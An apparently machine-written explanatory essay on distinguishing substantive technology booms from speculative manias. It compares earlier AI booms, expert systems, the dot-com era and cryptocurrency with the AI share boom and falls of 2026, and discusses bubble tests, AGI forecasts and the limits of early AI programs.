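# How to Tell a Real Technology Boom from a Speculative Mania: The Case of AI in the 2020s

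## Five technology booms and the question they raise

A technology boom is a surge of investment in a new technology over a few years. New companies form, newspapers cover the technology, and people with little connection to the field start investing. Railways had a boom in the nineteenth century, and the internet had one in the 1990s. Artificial intelligence (AI) is having one now, after at least two earlier booms.

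Some booms leave behind a technology that much of the economy comes to depend on, while in others most of the activity ends when the funding stops. Investors and governments want to know early which kind they are in, so they look at share prices, test scores, user numbers, revenue and costs.

The current boom also raises the question of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans, and many people who work on AI expect it. A forecast of when it will arrive is called an AGI timeline, and a "short" timeline puts the arrival within about ten years. A person can consistently believe that AI is useful and profitable and that AGI is forty years off, so an AGI timeline needs evidence beyond the boom's commercial success.

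### Boom, mania and bubble

In a substantive boom, the technology becomes more capable as money comes in, people keep using it after trying it, and customers pay for it. A speculative mania is a surge of investment driven mainly by rising prices or fashion, in a technology with little capability or use. Telling them apart requires looking at fundamentals, the measurable facts about a technology or business other than its price: what it does, who uses it, what it earns and what it costs.

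Econlib's *What Are Bubbles?* defines a bubble as the part of an asset's price that exceeds its fundamental value, which is the present value of the cash flows its holder expects to receive. If a share will pay $5 next year and every year after that, and investors want a 5% return, the share is worth 5 / 0.05 = $100. If it trades at $160, $60 of the price is a bubble. But if the payment grows by 3% a year, the share is worth 5 / (0.05 − 0.03) = $250, and $160 is a bargain. Measuring a bubble therefore requires a forecast of earnings, and during a boom people disagree about how much a new technology will earn.

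Economists do not fully agree on the definition either. *What are Asset Price Bubbles?* (2025) documents many definitions, along with repeated claims by economists that most of the profession shares a single one. One disagreement is over whether the cash flows used to justify a price should include the expected resale price. Econlib includes it, so a buyer who hopes for a higher price tomorrow can use that hope to justify today's price. A stricter definition counts only what the asset itself will earn. The difference matters most for assets that earn nothing, such as Bitcoin. CORE Econ's *Assets and price bubbles* lists digital currency such as Bitcoin, along with houses, art and shares, among the things people typically buy in the hope of selling for more than they paid. Under the stricter definition, the whole price of a bitcoin is a bubble, though many holders would disagree.

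Investors can also overbuild. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes financial bubbles from construction that runs far ahead of need, and gives the American railroads as its example of the second. The railroads borrowed heavily to lay new lines. Although the trains worked throughout, many of the companies went bankrupt when investors stopped buying their bonds, and the panic of 1873 followed.

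"Is the technology real?" and "are its prices too high?" are therefore separate questions, and every combination of answers is possible.

| | Prices roughly in line with later earnings | Prices far too high |
|---|---|---|
| The technology works and people use it | Relational databases in the 1980s | The internet in 1999 |
| The technology falls well short of its promise | General AI research in the 1960s, which lived on grants and had almost no shares to overprice | Expert-system tools and the special computers built for them, mid-1980s |

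The bottom-right cell is arguable because a few expert systems were worth what they cost. The table omits today's AI and cryptocurrency because people still disagree about where they go. AI belongs in the top row, but its column is disputed, while both the row and the column are disputed for cryptocurrency.

### The five booms

**AI, 1956 to the early 1970s.** The field took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and some of its founders hoped to build machines with general intelligence within a couple of decades, which did not happen. Very little private money was involved. According to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, the US military's research agency paid for most of the work, gave the bulk of its money to MIT and Stanford, and asked for no specific deliverables. The programs did well on small artificial problems, such as handling coloured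 blocks on a table, but researchers could not extend them to larger ones. American funding for machine translation dried up after a damning report in 1966, and the Lighthill report of 1973 did similar damage to AI in Britain. Many histories call what followed the first "AI winter". *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* disputes this with decent evidence, including that membership of the main professional group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. But membership counts measure interest, and the elite laboratories may well have struggled during that decade.

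**Expert systems, about 1980 to the late 1980s.** An expert system applied if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand from the knowledge of human specialists. The best-known one, XCON, configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which credited it and a related system with saving more than $40 million a year. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. But the systems were unreliable near the limits of what their rules covered, could not learn, and were expensive to update. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, and few other companies could afford that. The four leading specialist firms that Senator names have all since disappeared. Rule-based processing survived as a feature of ordinary database software.

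**Dot-com and telecom, 1995 to 2002.** The promise was that commerce and communication would move onto the internet. Investors bought shares in companies with almost no earnings, and telecom firms laid more than 80 million miles of optical fiber across the United States. Share prices began to collapse in March 2000, and Yahoo fell from about $240 to $30 within a year. *Everyone’s wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025) reports that shares in Corning, the largest maker of optical fiber, fell from nearly $100 in 2000 to about $1 in 2002, and that 85% to 95% of the fiber from the 1990s was still unused four years after the crash. Commerce and communication did move onto the internet, but it took longer than the investors of 1999 had assumed, and much of the profit went to companies such as Google and Facebook that were small or did not exist when the shares peaked.

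**Cryptocurrency, from 2009.** Bitcoin began in January 2009 as electronic money that people could hold and send without a bank. Thousands of other digital currencies followed, along with promises to rebuild lending, contracts and ownership on the same technology. Bitcoin's price has since fallen by three quarters or more several times, and each time it later passed its old peak. Trading has been the most visible use throughout, and payment for everyday goods has remained a small one. After more than fifteen years the boom has not ended, but cryptocurrency has not become the replacement for banks that its founders described.

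**AI, from 2020.** The present boom rests on large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and can write, answer questions, produce software and carry out tasks. ChatGPT brought them to the general public in November 2022. EconoFact notes that individuals and firms adopted such chatbots faster than earlier computing products. The promises range from better office software to AGI. Senator cites a Stanford figure that puts corporate investment in AI above $252 billion in 2024. That figure and the $1 billion for 1985 measure slightly different things, but the gap is much too wide for inflation or definitions to explain. The outcome is still uncertain, even after the fall in AI shares during 2026.

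### What each AI boom promised

Predictions of thinking machines were more prominent in the first AI boom than in the second, though people often describe both as failed predictions of this kind and the current boom as the third in the series. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, read several histories of the field and tracked down the original text of many old forecasts. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, when founders such as Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky made their well-known predictions. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial products.

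Part of Muehlhauser's evidence is that a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI contained only three individual ones made between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated from computer power and had no apparent connection to expert systems. Senior researchers also warned their colleagues about inflated expectations at a 1984 conference panel, where the phrase "AI winter" originated. He calls the evidence mixed, and the collection included only forecasts that happened to be easy to find, so it is weak evidence that few people made any. Still, his reading fits what the companies of the 1980s were selling.

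Not everyone shared the optimism of the first boom. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected adult-human-level machine intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer.

The five cases test different claims. The 1960s tested whether success on small problems foretells general intelligence. The 1980s tested whether a technology that pays off at a showcase company will pay off elsewhere. The dot-com years are the best example of investors being right about a technology but badly wrong about its price, though they offer no evidence about machine intelligence. Cryptocurrency shows how long prices can stay high while people argue about what the technology is for. In the AI boom of the 2020s, people are making both the 1960s claim about general intelligence and the 1980s claim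 about wider payoffs, and one could be true without the other.

### How AGI forecasts moved after 2020

On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median forecast for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020. By February 2026 it was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, and late that year Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed April 2030. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks named forecasters and finds that most moved their dates closer up to 2025, several pushed them back during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved closer again. Some people think these forecasters are learning from evidence. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the forecasts of the previous 18 months and found that most underestimated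 progress. In August 2025, Todd's own guess, more bullish than most, was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Other people attribute the shorter timelines to hype. Company leaders benefit from short timelines when they raise money, Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually keen on AI, and the field has over-promised before. Todd's results are good evidence that recent progress was not mostly talk, but they cover measures such as test scores and revenue, so they cannot show that the AGI forecasts are right.

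Forecasters also still disagree widely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think it likely that at some point in 2027 a company will have AI researchers better than its best human ones. The expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which answered in April and May, gave a median year of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Some of that gap comes from how the milestones are defined. The panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Metaculus question requires some robotic skill, which makes it harder to satisfy, but no long projects or original research, which makes it easier.

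### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator is useful for judging a boom if its readings differed between substantive booms and manias. The standard measure of this difference is the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of a reading in a substantive boom divided by its probability in a mania. Suppose, with invented numbers, that share prices triple in eight out of ten substantive booms and nine out of ten manias. The ratio is 8/9, so someone who started at even odds and saw prices triple should lower their probability that the boom is substantive only from 50% to 47%. If most customers renew their contracts in eight out of ten substantive booms but only two out of ten manias, the ratio is 4, and seeing most customers renew should raise that probability from 50% to 80%.

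Relational databases, which now store most corporate records, and expert systems come close to a natural experiment because they looked so alike at the start. According to Communications of the ACM, both began as bold ideas that many people doubted, had impressive prototypes, and reached the market through start-ups with close university ties. Those signs were about as likely to appear in a fad as in a lasting technology. The two differed in whether an ordinary company could keep the product running without hiring a team of specialists, which became clear only after the sale.

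Investors must also have been able to read the indicator accurately at the time. In the late 1990s the telecom company WorldCom spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Smith writes that it was actually doubling once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. Traffic was the right thing to measure, but investors who relied on the published figure badly overestimated its growth.

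Muehlhauser had the same difficulty when evaluating arguments. He judged that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been largely right in 1965 about the weaknesses of AI at the time, but said he could not be sure he would have been persuaded without knowing how the next fifty years went.

Five booms are also a small sample, and two of them are still running. Some indicators don't exist for all five, because the AI laboratories of the 1960s had no share price and hardly any customers. A sign that separates the good cases from the bad ones could do so by luck, so it is much more convincing if there is also a reason why it would be hard to produce in a mania.

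## What market prices can and cannot show

Share prices are the easiest indicator to follow in a boom, since they change every day and anyone can look them up. To learn anything from them about a bubble, an investor has to split the price into two parts, which economists write as

P = F + B

A market price is the sum of an asset's fundamental value and any bubble, but only the price is visible. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes the search for a bubble circular. Measuring the bubble requires knowing the fundamental value, and working out that value from past prices requires knowing that those prices contained no bubble.

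Analysts can estimate F fairly well for an electricity company with fifty years of accounts. A young industry has no such record, and nobody can forecast its growth to within one percentage point. A difference that small can double the estimate of F. The share in the earlier example, which pays $5 next year to investors who want a 5% return, is worth $250 if the payment grows by 3% a year and $500 if it grows by 4%.

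*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites the economist Eugene Fama's point that anyone who calls a share overpriced is relying on a model of what it should cost. The mistake could therefore be in the model rather than the market.

### A crash without a bubble

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi showed that shares in a new technology can soar and then crash even if every investor is rational. In their model, most of the economy uses an old technology while a few small firms try a new one. Nobody knows how productive the new one is, but people learn by watching those firms. If the results are good enough, the whole economy switches to it.

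At the start, uncertainty about growth pushes prices up, because very fast growth adds more to a share's value than very slow growth takes away. Suppose investors think the $5 payment is equally likely to grow by 0% or by 4% a year. The share is worth $100 in the first case and $500 in the second, so its expected value is $300. If investors were certain of 2% growth, the average of the two rates, the share would be worth only $167.

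Investors also accept a fairly low return at this stage. If the new technology fails, a few small firms go under, and investors with diversified portfolios lose little. As good results come in, wide adoption becomes more likely, and everybody's wages and investments start to depend on the technology. Diversifying then no longer protects investors, so they demand a higher return for holding the shares.

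Say they now want 7% instead of 5%, and the good results have raised the chance of 4% growth from one half to three quarters. The share is worth 0.25 × $71 + 0.75 × $167, or about $143. The news about the technology was good, and the price still fell by more than half. (These numbers are invented and much simpler than the model, but the mechanism is the same.)

When shares in a new technology rise and then fall, the price chart looks exactly like a bubble. Pástor and Veronesi argue that investors cannot predict the fall, because they do not know beforehand whether the economy will adopt the technology. They found price patterns that fit their model in American railroad shares before the Civil War and in internet shares between 1992 and 2005.

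I̶t is harder to believe that this explains the whole of the dot-com crash.

The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy US share index, lost 78% of its value, and a fall that large would be rational only if the return investors demand rose very sharply. Still, the model is a good reason not to treat a crash as proof of an earlier bubble.

### Testing for explosive prices

Economists have also looked for bubbles in the shape of the price curve. The most widely used method, PSY, comes from *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* (Phillips, Shi and Yu, 2015). Central banks use it to watch markets.

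The method relies on the bubble part of a price paying no cash. Investors will hold it only if they expect it to grow at the rate of return they require, so a bubble should make prices accelerate. For example, if a share has $100 of fundamental value growing at 2% a year and $10 of bubble growing at 10%, its price at first grows by 2.7% a year. As the bubble gradually becomes most of the price, the growth rate climbs towards 10%.

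An ordinary share price behaves roughly like a random walk, in which each change is unpredictable and has nothing to do with how high the price already is. To check for this, the PSY test fits an equation to the data:

change in price = a + b × (previous price) + noise

If b is zero, the price is a random walk. If b is positive, the price rises faster as it gets higher, which economists call explosive. The test repeats the calculation over many stretches of the data with different start and end dates, because a six-month bubble would disappear in a thirty-year average. Researchers then compare the strongest result with those from the same procedure on thousands of simulated random walks. At the usual 5% level, only one random walk in twenty would produce a result that strong.

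Concluding that "explosive" prices are a "bubble" requires assuming that F itself does not accelerate. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when it does by simulating share prices in an economy without a bubble, where a new technology raises dividend growth for a while and then its effect fades. Investors in the simulation anticipate the higher dividends, so prices accelerate early in the adoption. The PSY test should have raised a false alarm in 5% of the samples, but it raised one in 93% when applied to prices with the trend removed and in 100% when applied to prices relative to dividends.

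With a false-alarm rate of 93%, the test provides almost no evidence of a bubble. Even if it caught every real bubble, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.93, or about 1.08, which would raise the probability of a bubble from 50% to 52%. But the false-alarm rate depends on the strength of the simulated technology effect, and the real effect may be weaker.

### Subtracting the technology

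Chen and colleagues then tried to estimate F and remove it. They measured how the Nasdaq had moved with productivity, patents and business investment in information technology (IT) during a calm period before each boom. They used that relationship to predict prices during the boom, then ran the PSY test on the gap between actual and predicted prices.

For the dot-com years, the ordinary test found explosive prices in May 1996 and from November 1999 to March 2000. After the adjustment, only December 1999 to March 2000 remained. On this reading, technology explains much of the rise of the 1990s, and the mania was confined to the last few months. The evidence is thin, though, because the adjusted result is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level and disappears with some other choices of calm period.

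For 2020 to 2025, they found no explosive prices in the Nasdaq either before or after the adjustment, so the adjustment had nothing to remove. The index was on average about 17% below the level predicted from the technology measures. The adjustment made more difference for single companies. The ordinary test flagged Microsoft, Alphabet, Tesla and Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. After the adjustment, only Tesla and Apple stood out.

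Chen and colleagues caution that a bubble can itself raise investment and patenting, because companies with expensive shares can easily raise money. The adjustment then counts part of the bubble as technology and subtracts it, so a negative result does not prove that there was no bubble. This problem does not undermine a positive result. They also found that the relationship between technology and prices was unstable in both periods.

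The instability matters a lot for AI. An extra 1% of IT investment went with a Nasdaq about 0.5% higher in the data for 1975 to 1990, and about 2.1% higher in the data for 2006 to 2019. Applying the second figure to a period of record data center construction makes the estimate of F rise with the spending, even if the spending never earns anything. Since many people suspect that companies are spending too much, this comes close to assuming the answer. The data also end in December 2025, before the falls of 2026.

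Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, built a test that allows for large changes in volatility over time. It dates the start of the dot-com bubble to April 1995, more than four years before Chen and colleagues' date. An investor who sold in April 1995 would have done badly, because the Nasdaq stayed above that month's level even at the bottom of the crash in 2002. Sarkar and Wells also found a bubble in Nvidia between January and August 2024, but Nvidia's shares reached a record high in October 2026.

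Wang and Chen assess each layer of the AI industry separately because they think it is a mistake to ask about AI as a whole. Writing in May 2026, they considered the largest listed suppliers of AI infrastructure well supported by real revenue, high margins and products in short supply. They saw signs of a bubble in privately held model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data center projects. This approach seems more useful than a single verdict, though placing a company in a layer still requires guessing its future earnings.

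### How often run-ups end in crashes

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019) studied sharp price rises without estimating fundamental value. They identified all 40 cases since the 1920s in which the shares of an American industry had at least doubled within two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40% or more at some point in the following two years.

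The probability of a crash increased with the size of the rise, from about 20% after a rise of 50% relative to the market to about 80% after a rise of 150%. But average returns after a run-up were not unusually low, because the industries that did not crash often kept rising. Even in the industries that did crash, prices rose by about another 30% between the time the run-up first met the definition and the peak around half a year later, so investors who sold at the first warning often missed months of gains.

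Some features made a crash more likely, including rising volatility, accelerating prices and companies issuing many new shares. The last of these fits 2026, when the two largest share listings on record took place. But several of the 40 cases belong to the same market-wide booms, so the study has fewer than 40 independent cases. It also measured only what happened to prices and did not sort the industries by whether their technology succeeded.

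### Two theories of technology bubbles

Perez (2002) argues in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* that bubbles are a normal stage in the development of a major technology. She describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, each with two phases. In the installation phase, investors put large sums into new companies and infrastructure, and share prices stop tracking earnings. A crash follows. In the deployment phase, businesses across the economy learn to use what investors funded, and most of the gains arrive. The railways and the internet fit this account.

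All five of Perez's cases are technologies that succeeded. Expert systems also had a boom and a crash, but no golden age of deployment followed. So if AI shares crash, we cannot conclude from Perez's theory that one will follow. Perez has also described AI as part of the computer revolution that began in 1971. If so, that revolution's crash already happened in 2000, and it is unclear whether the theory predicts another.

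Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, did include the technologies that had no bubble. They compared dozens of innovations over about 150 years and identified four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- People are very uncertain about how the technology will make money.
- Investors can buy "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it.
- Many inexperienced investors are in the market.
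- The technology makes a good story, which leads people to similar hopes about its future.

AI clearly meets the first and the last, but the other two are less clear. Much of the spending on AI comes from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which also have other large businesses. Anthropic, the first big developer of AI models to sell shares to the public, did so only in November 2026, when prices were already falling. Individual investors traded about $772 million of its shares on the first day, the most for a new listing since at least 2012. Yet Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* that most clients who manage their own investments at Vanguard, a large fund company, stayed out.

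A more general objection is that two people can score the same technology differently, especially on how good its story is, and hindsight makes this worse. The four conditions also concern only how likely a bubble is and can't be used to estimate its size. A technology can meet all four and still change the economy, as the internet did.

### AI shares in 2026

AI shares fell more than once in 2026. The Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange, dropped more than 10% from its February high and then recovered. *Is AI 'one big bubble'?* (Ruwitch, 2026) linked another sell-off in June to doubts about whether AI spending was worthwhile. AI shares fell much further in the autumn.

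The leading shares did not all peak together. According to FX168's *AI股崩盘只是开始？* (2026), the software and cloud company Oracle peaked in 2025 and had fallen about 65% by 17 November 2026. Nvidia was down about 35% from its October record. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had lost more than 73%.

The Wall Street Journal compared these falls with those of 2000. Kommersant's *WSJ увидела сходство распродаж акций ИИ с крахом доткомов* (2026) gives the newspaper's figures, measured from each year's high:

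| | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| S&P 500 index | nearly 15% | 12% |

The Journal saw one important difference from 2000, when losses spread across many kinds of company. The losses of 2026 were mostly in AI-related businesses. It attributed part of the 2026 fall to a speculative bubble in data centers and their equipment. Shares in Micron, which makes memory chips, nearly quadrupled in three months and then lost more than half their value. It is hard to think of news about memory chips that would justify both moves within a year. CoreWeave's shares more than quadrupled after the company listed in 2025 and then returned to their starting price.

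Share prices had been less extreme than in 2000 by some measures. The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not*, written before the autumn fall, put technology shares at about 30 times the next year's expected earnings, compared with 50 at the dot-com peak. Nvidia traded at about 41 times earnings, while the network equipment maker Cisco had traded at 200 times in 2000. But Nvidia's earnings come largely from other companies' spending on AI. If that spending is excessive, both Nvidia's earnings and its share price are too high, and the ratio between them can look reasonable until both fall.

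Anthropic sold shares at $83 in its initial public offering, and they began trading on 19 November. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that they ended the first day just above $97 while American share indexes were at seven-month lows. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and $93.5 billion once the banks had used their option to buy more shares. Either figure is a record. The next day the shares fell 8.5%, to about 7% above the offer price.

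At that point the company was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Whether that is too much depends on the forecast for sales and profit. Suppose that in five years Anthropic keeps a quarter of its sales as profit and investors pay 20 times profit for its shares, which would make the company worth five times its sales. For investors who bought at that earlier price to earn 10% a year, sales would have to grow about thirteenfold over the five years, or 67% a year. That would be very fast growth for a company of this size, though not impossible, and lower profit margins would require even faster growth.

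Funds that copy share indexes buy a company's shares because it joins the index, so their buying has little to do with any forecast of its value. Reuters cites an estimate that such funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year.

### What a crash would say about the technology

People disagree about what the autumn fall in prices means. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, sees it as investors' judgment on how companies pay for AI, and points to interest rates. Yields on ten-year US government bonds were near 5%, and the Federal Reserve was still raising rates. Higher rates can lower share prices sharply even when there is no news about the technology. A share whose $5 annual dividend grows by 3% a year is worth $250 when investors require a 5% return, but $167, a third less, when they require 6%.

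Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the field, blames the technology more directly in *The great Generative AI unraveling*. Marcus argues that language models are too unreliable to give most customers a good return, and that competitors with similar products will keep undercutting each other's prices. Both explanations could be partly right, and both predict a fall in share prices.

Nvidia's news that week fits Croucher's account better. The company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the year before, but its shares fell 23% over the week. Its chief executive had just resigned in a scandal, which explains some of the drop, and the shares jumped when the board brought him back. Customers were plainly still buying chips, but orders can hold up for a while after investors lose confidence. According to FX168, Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard warned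 that investors took comfort from strong demand and profits in the early months of the 2000 crash too.

A crash is weak evidence about whether a technology works. Shares crashed after both the internet boom and the expert-system boom, so a crash is about as likely when a technology works as when it doesn't. The cause of the crash is more informative. If AI shares fell because customers were cancelling their contracts, the cancellations would be strong evidence against the technology, and anyone could look for them without waiting for share prices to move.

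A crash can still affect how the technology develops. According to the Journal's analysis, further falls could cut investment in AI infrastructure, which would hurt equipment makers, energy suppliers and their lenders. AI developers need a great deal of computing power to train better models. If money for it became scarce, AGI could arrive later, even if the researchers were right about how to build it.

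## Early AI successes on small problems and the signs that they would not scale

AI research in the 1960s had no share prices to watch, so people had to judge its prospects from the programs. They disagreed about whether methods that worked on very small problems would also work on larger ones.

### What the programs did

The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the mid-1950s, proved theorems in logic by searching for a chain of permitted steps that led to each theorem. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which steps to try. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reports that it proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work of logic. Another program, by the logician Hao Wang, proved all 52 in less than five minutes without any heuristics, so the theorems were evidently an easier test than they looked.

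Newell, Shaw and Simon designed their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), to handle many kinds of problem. It compared the current situation with the goal and chose an action that would reduce the difference. In one puzzle it solved, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A position in the puzzle is defined by how many of each are on each bank and where the boat is, so there are at most 32 positions.

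Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a program that played checkers. It looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and improved with practice until it beat a former Connecticut champion. Chess programs did less well. In 1956 a program at the Los Alamos laboratory beat a beginner on a reduced six-by-six board. Newell, Shaw and Simon then wrote a program for the full game, and in 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves.

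Machine translation had its first famous demonstration in January 1954, when a computer at IBM translated Russian sentences into English for a joint project with Georgetown University. The output was readable ("TNT is prepared from coal"), but the organisers had chosen simple sentences, and five of the eleven that a government committee later reprinted are about crude oil.

The most admired program of the period was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT near the period's end. It held typed conversations in English about a simulated table of coloured blocks. According to *Visualizing Natural Language Descriptions* (2016), its simulated arm could only grasp a block, move it and let go. The command "Put the red pyramid on the block in the box" could mean moving a pyramid that is already on the block into the box, or placing the pyramid on a block that is in the box. SHRDLU resolved such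 ambiguities by consulting its model of the table, for instance by checking whether there was only one red pyramid. This worked because the computer's memory held every fact about the table. According to *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023), SHRDLU had no outside world to perceive, did not learn new words, and could never meet an unfamiliar kind of object.

### The predictions

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. A computer did beat the world chess champion, but only in 1997. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

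In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that around 1978 machines would start designing better machines and set off an explosion of scientific progress. By 1970 he was predicting a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, his date for nearly the same event had moved sixteen years later.

Some of the most famous quotations from the period are unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to doubt the quotation. Minsky denied it and wrote a long rebuttal, and a Stanford researcher the reporter had visited said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

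Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face services, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. But this context mostly softens his claim about jobs, and what he predicted machines could do is still very bold.

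The famous forecasts may not have been typical of the field either. Only 27% of the computer scientists in the 1972 survey expected human-level machines within 20 years. Muehlhauser found no earlier survey, so we do not know how many researchers would have agreed with Simon in 1957. Most early papers gave no dates, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a forecast.

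### Combinatorial explosion

Many of these programs worked by searching through possibilities, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly with the size of the problem. If a game allows b moves in each position, a program that looks d moves ahead has to examine about b^d positions (counting each player's turn as one move). Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, use the usual figure for chess of about 35 moves per position. Here is how long the search takes on an imaginary computer that examines 1,000 positions a second, and on one that is 1,000 times faster:

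| Moves ahead | Positions | Slower computer | Faster computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 25 minutes | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 21 days | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 71 years | 26 days |

A computer that is k times faster can search log(k)/log(b) moves deeper in the same time, where b is the number of possible moves at each turn. If b is 35, a computer a thousand times faster can search only about 1.9 moves deeper, or roughly six moves ahead in the time the slower one needs for four.

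Checkers has far fewer possible moves than chess, about seven per position, so the same improvement lets a program look three and a half moves further ahead. A program that looks six moves ahead examines about 118,000 positions in checkers and 1.8 billion in chess. Samuel's success in checkers was therefore little evidence of how soon a computer would play good chess.

Programmers found ways to skip much of the search. One of the best, alpha-beta pruning, abandons a line of play as soon as one player clearly has a better alternative. At best, it reduces the number of positions to about the square root of b^d. A thousandfold faster computer then gains nearly four moves instead of two, but the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth.

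The same difficulty arises when a program has to combine facts. Ten facts can form about 1,000 combinations, twenty about a million, and a hundred more than 10^30. A program that tries combinations blindly can handle blocks on a table, but an ordinary kitchen involves too many facts for this method to work.

### Warnings at the time

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who followed machine translation research closely, thought its main goal was out of reach. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) describes a child who finds a lost toy box: "The box was in the pen." Readers know this must be a playpen because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen, but no dictionary contains that information. A programmer could add a special rule for the sentence, but the rule would fail on the next example. When colleagues suggested giving the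 machine the missing knowledge, Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia" and the ability to draw endless inferences from it, which he thought absurd.

Bar-Hillel also warned that early progress would make a program's makers think they had nearly finished. A program might reduce the possible translations of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, but those eighty come from the few words that are hardest to translate. He expected the last 20% of the work to take many times as much effort as the first 80%.

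Dreyfus called the general mistake the "first-step fallacy", a name he borrowed from Bar-Hillel. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his definition of it as the belief that AI lies at the end of a continuum, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress towards it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. A first success can lead to a second, but we can't tell from it alone how many steps remain or whether each will be harder than the last. To find out, we need results on problems of several sizes and a record of the resources each one required.

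In 1965 Dreyfus described a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. His best example was Herbert Gelernter's program for proving theorems in school geometry. In 1960, after its first successes, Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but by then they were not. Newell had admitted in 1962 that most of the problems in organising programs like the General Problem Solver were still at least partly unsolved. Dreyfus thought progress had stalled because people notice what matters in a situation without checking every possibility, and digital computers could not do this.

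The best measurements came from ALPAC (1966), a report by a committee that advised the American government on machine translation. It found that no one had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text. In one study, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project had to rely on human editors, and the edited translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary human translations.

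ALPAC also printed recent translations of an ordinary Russian article on space biology, including one with phrases such as "the maritime piglets" for guinea pigs. It then reprinted the sentences from 1954, which were easier to read. The later systems were translating text that nobody had selected for them, so they had not necessarily become worse. Hutchins (1996) reports in *ALPAC* that the loss of American funding that followed lasted about twenty years.

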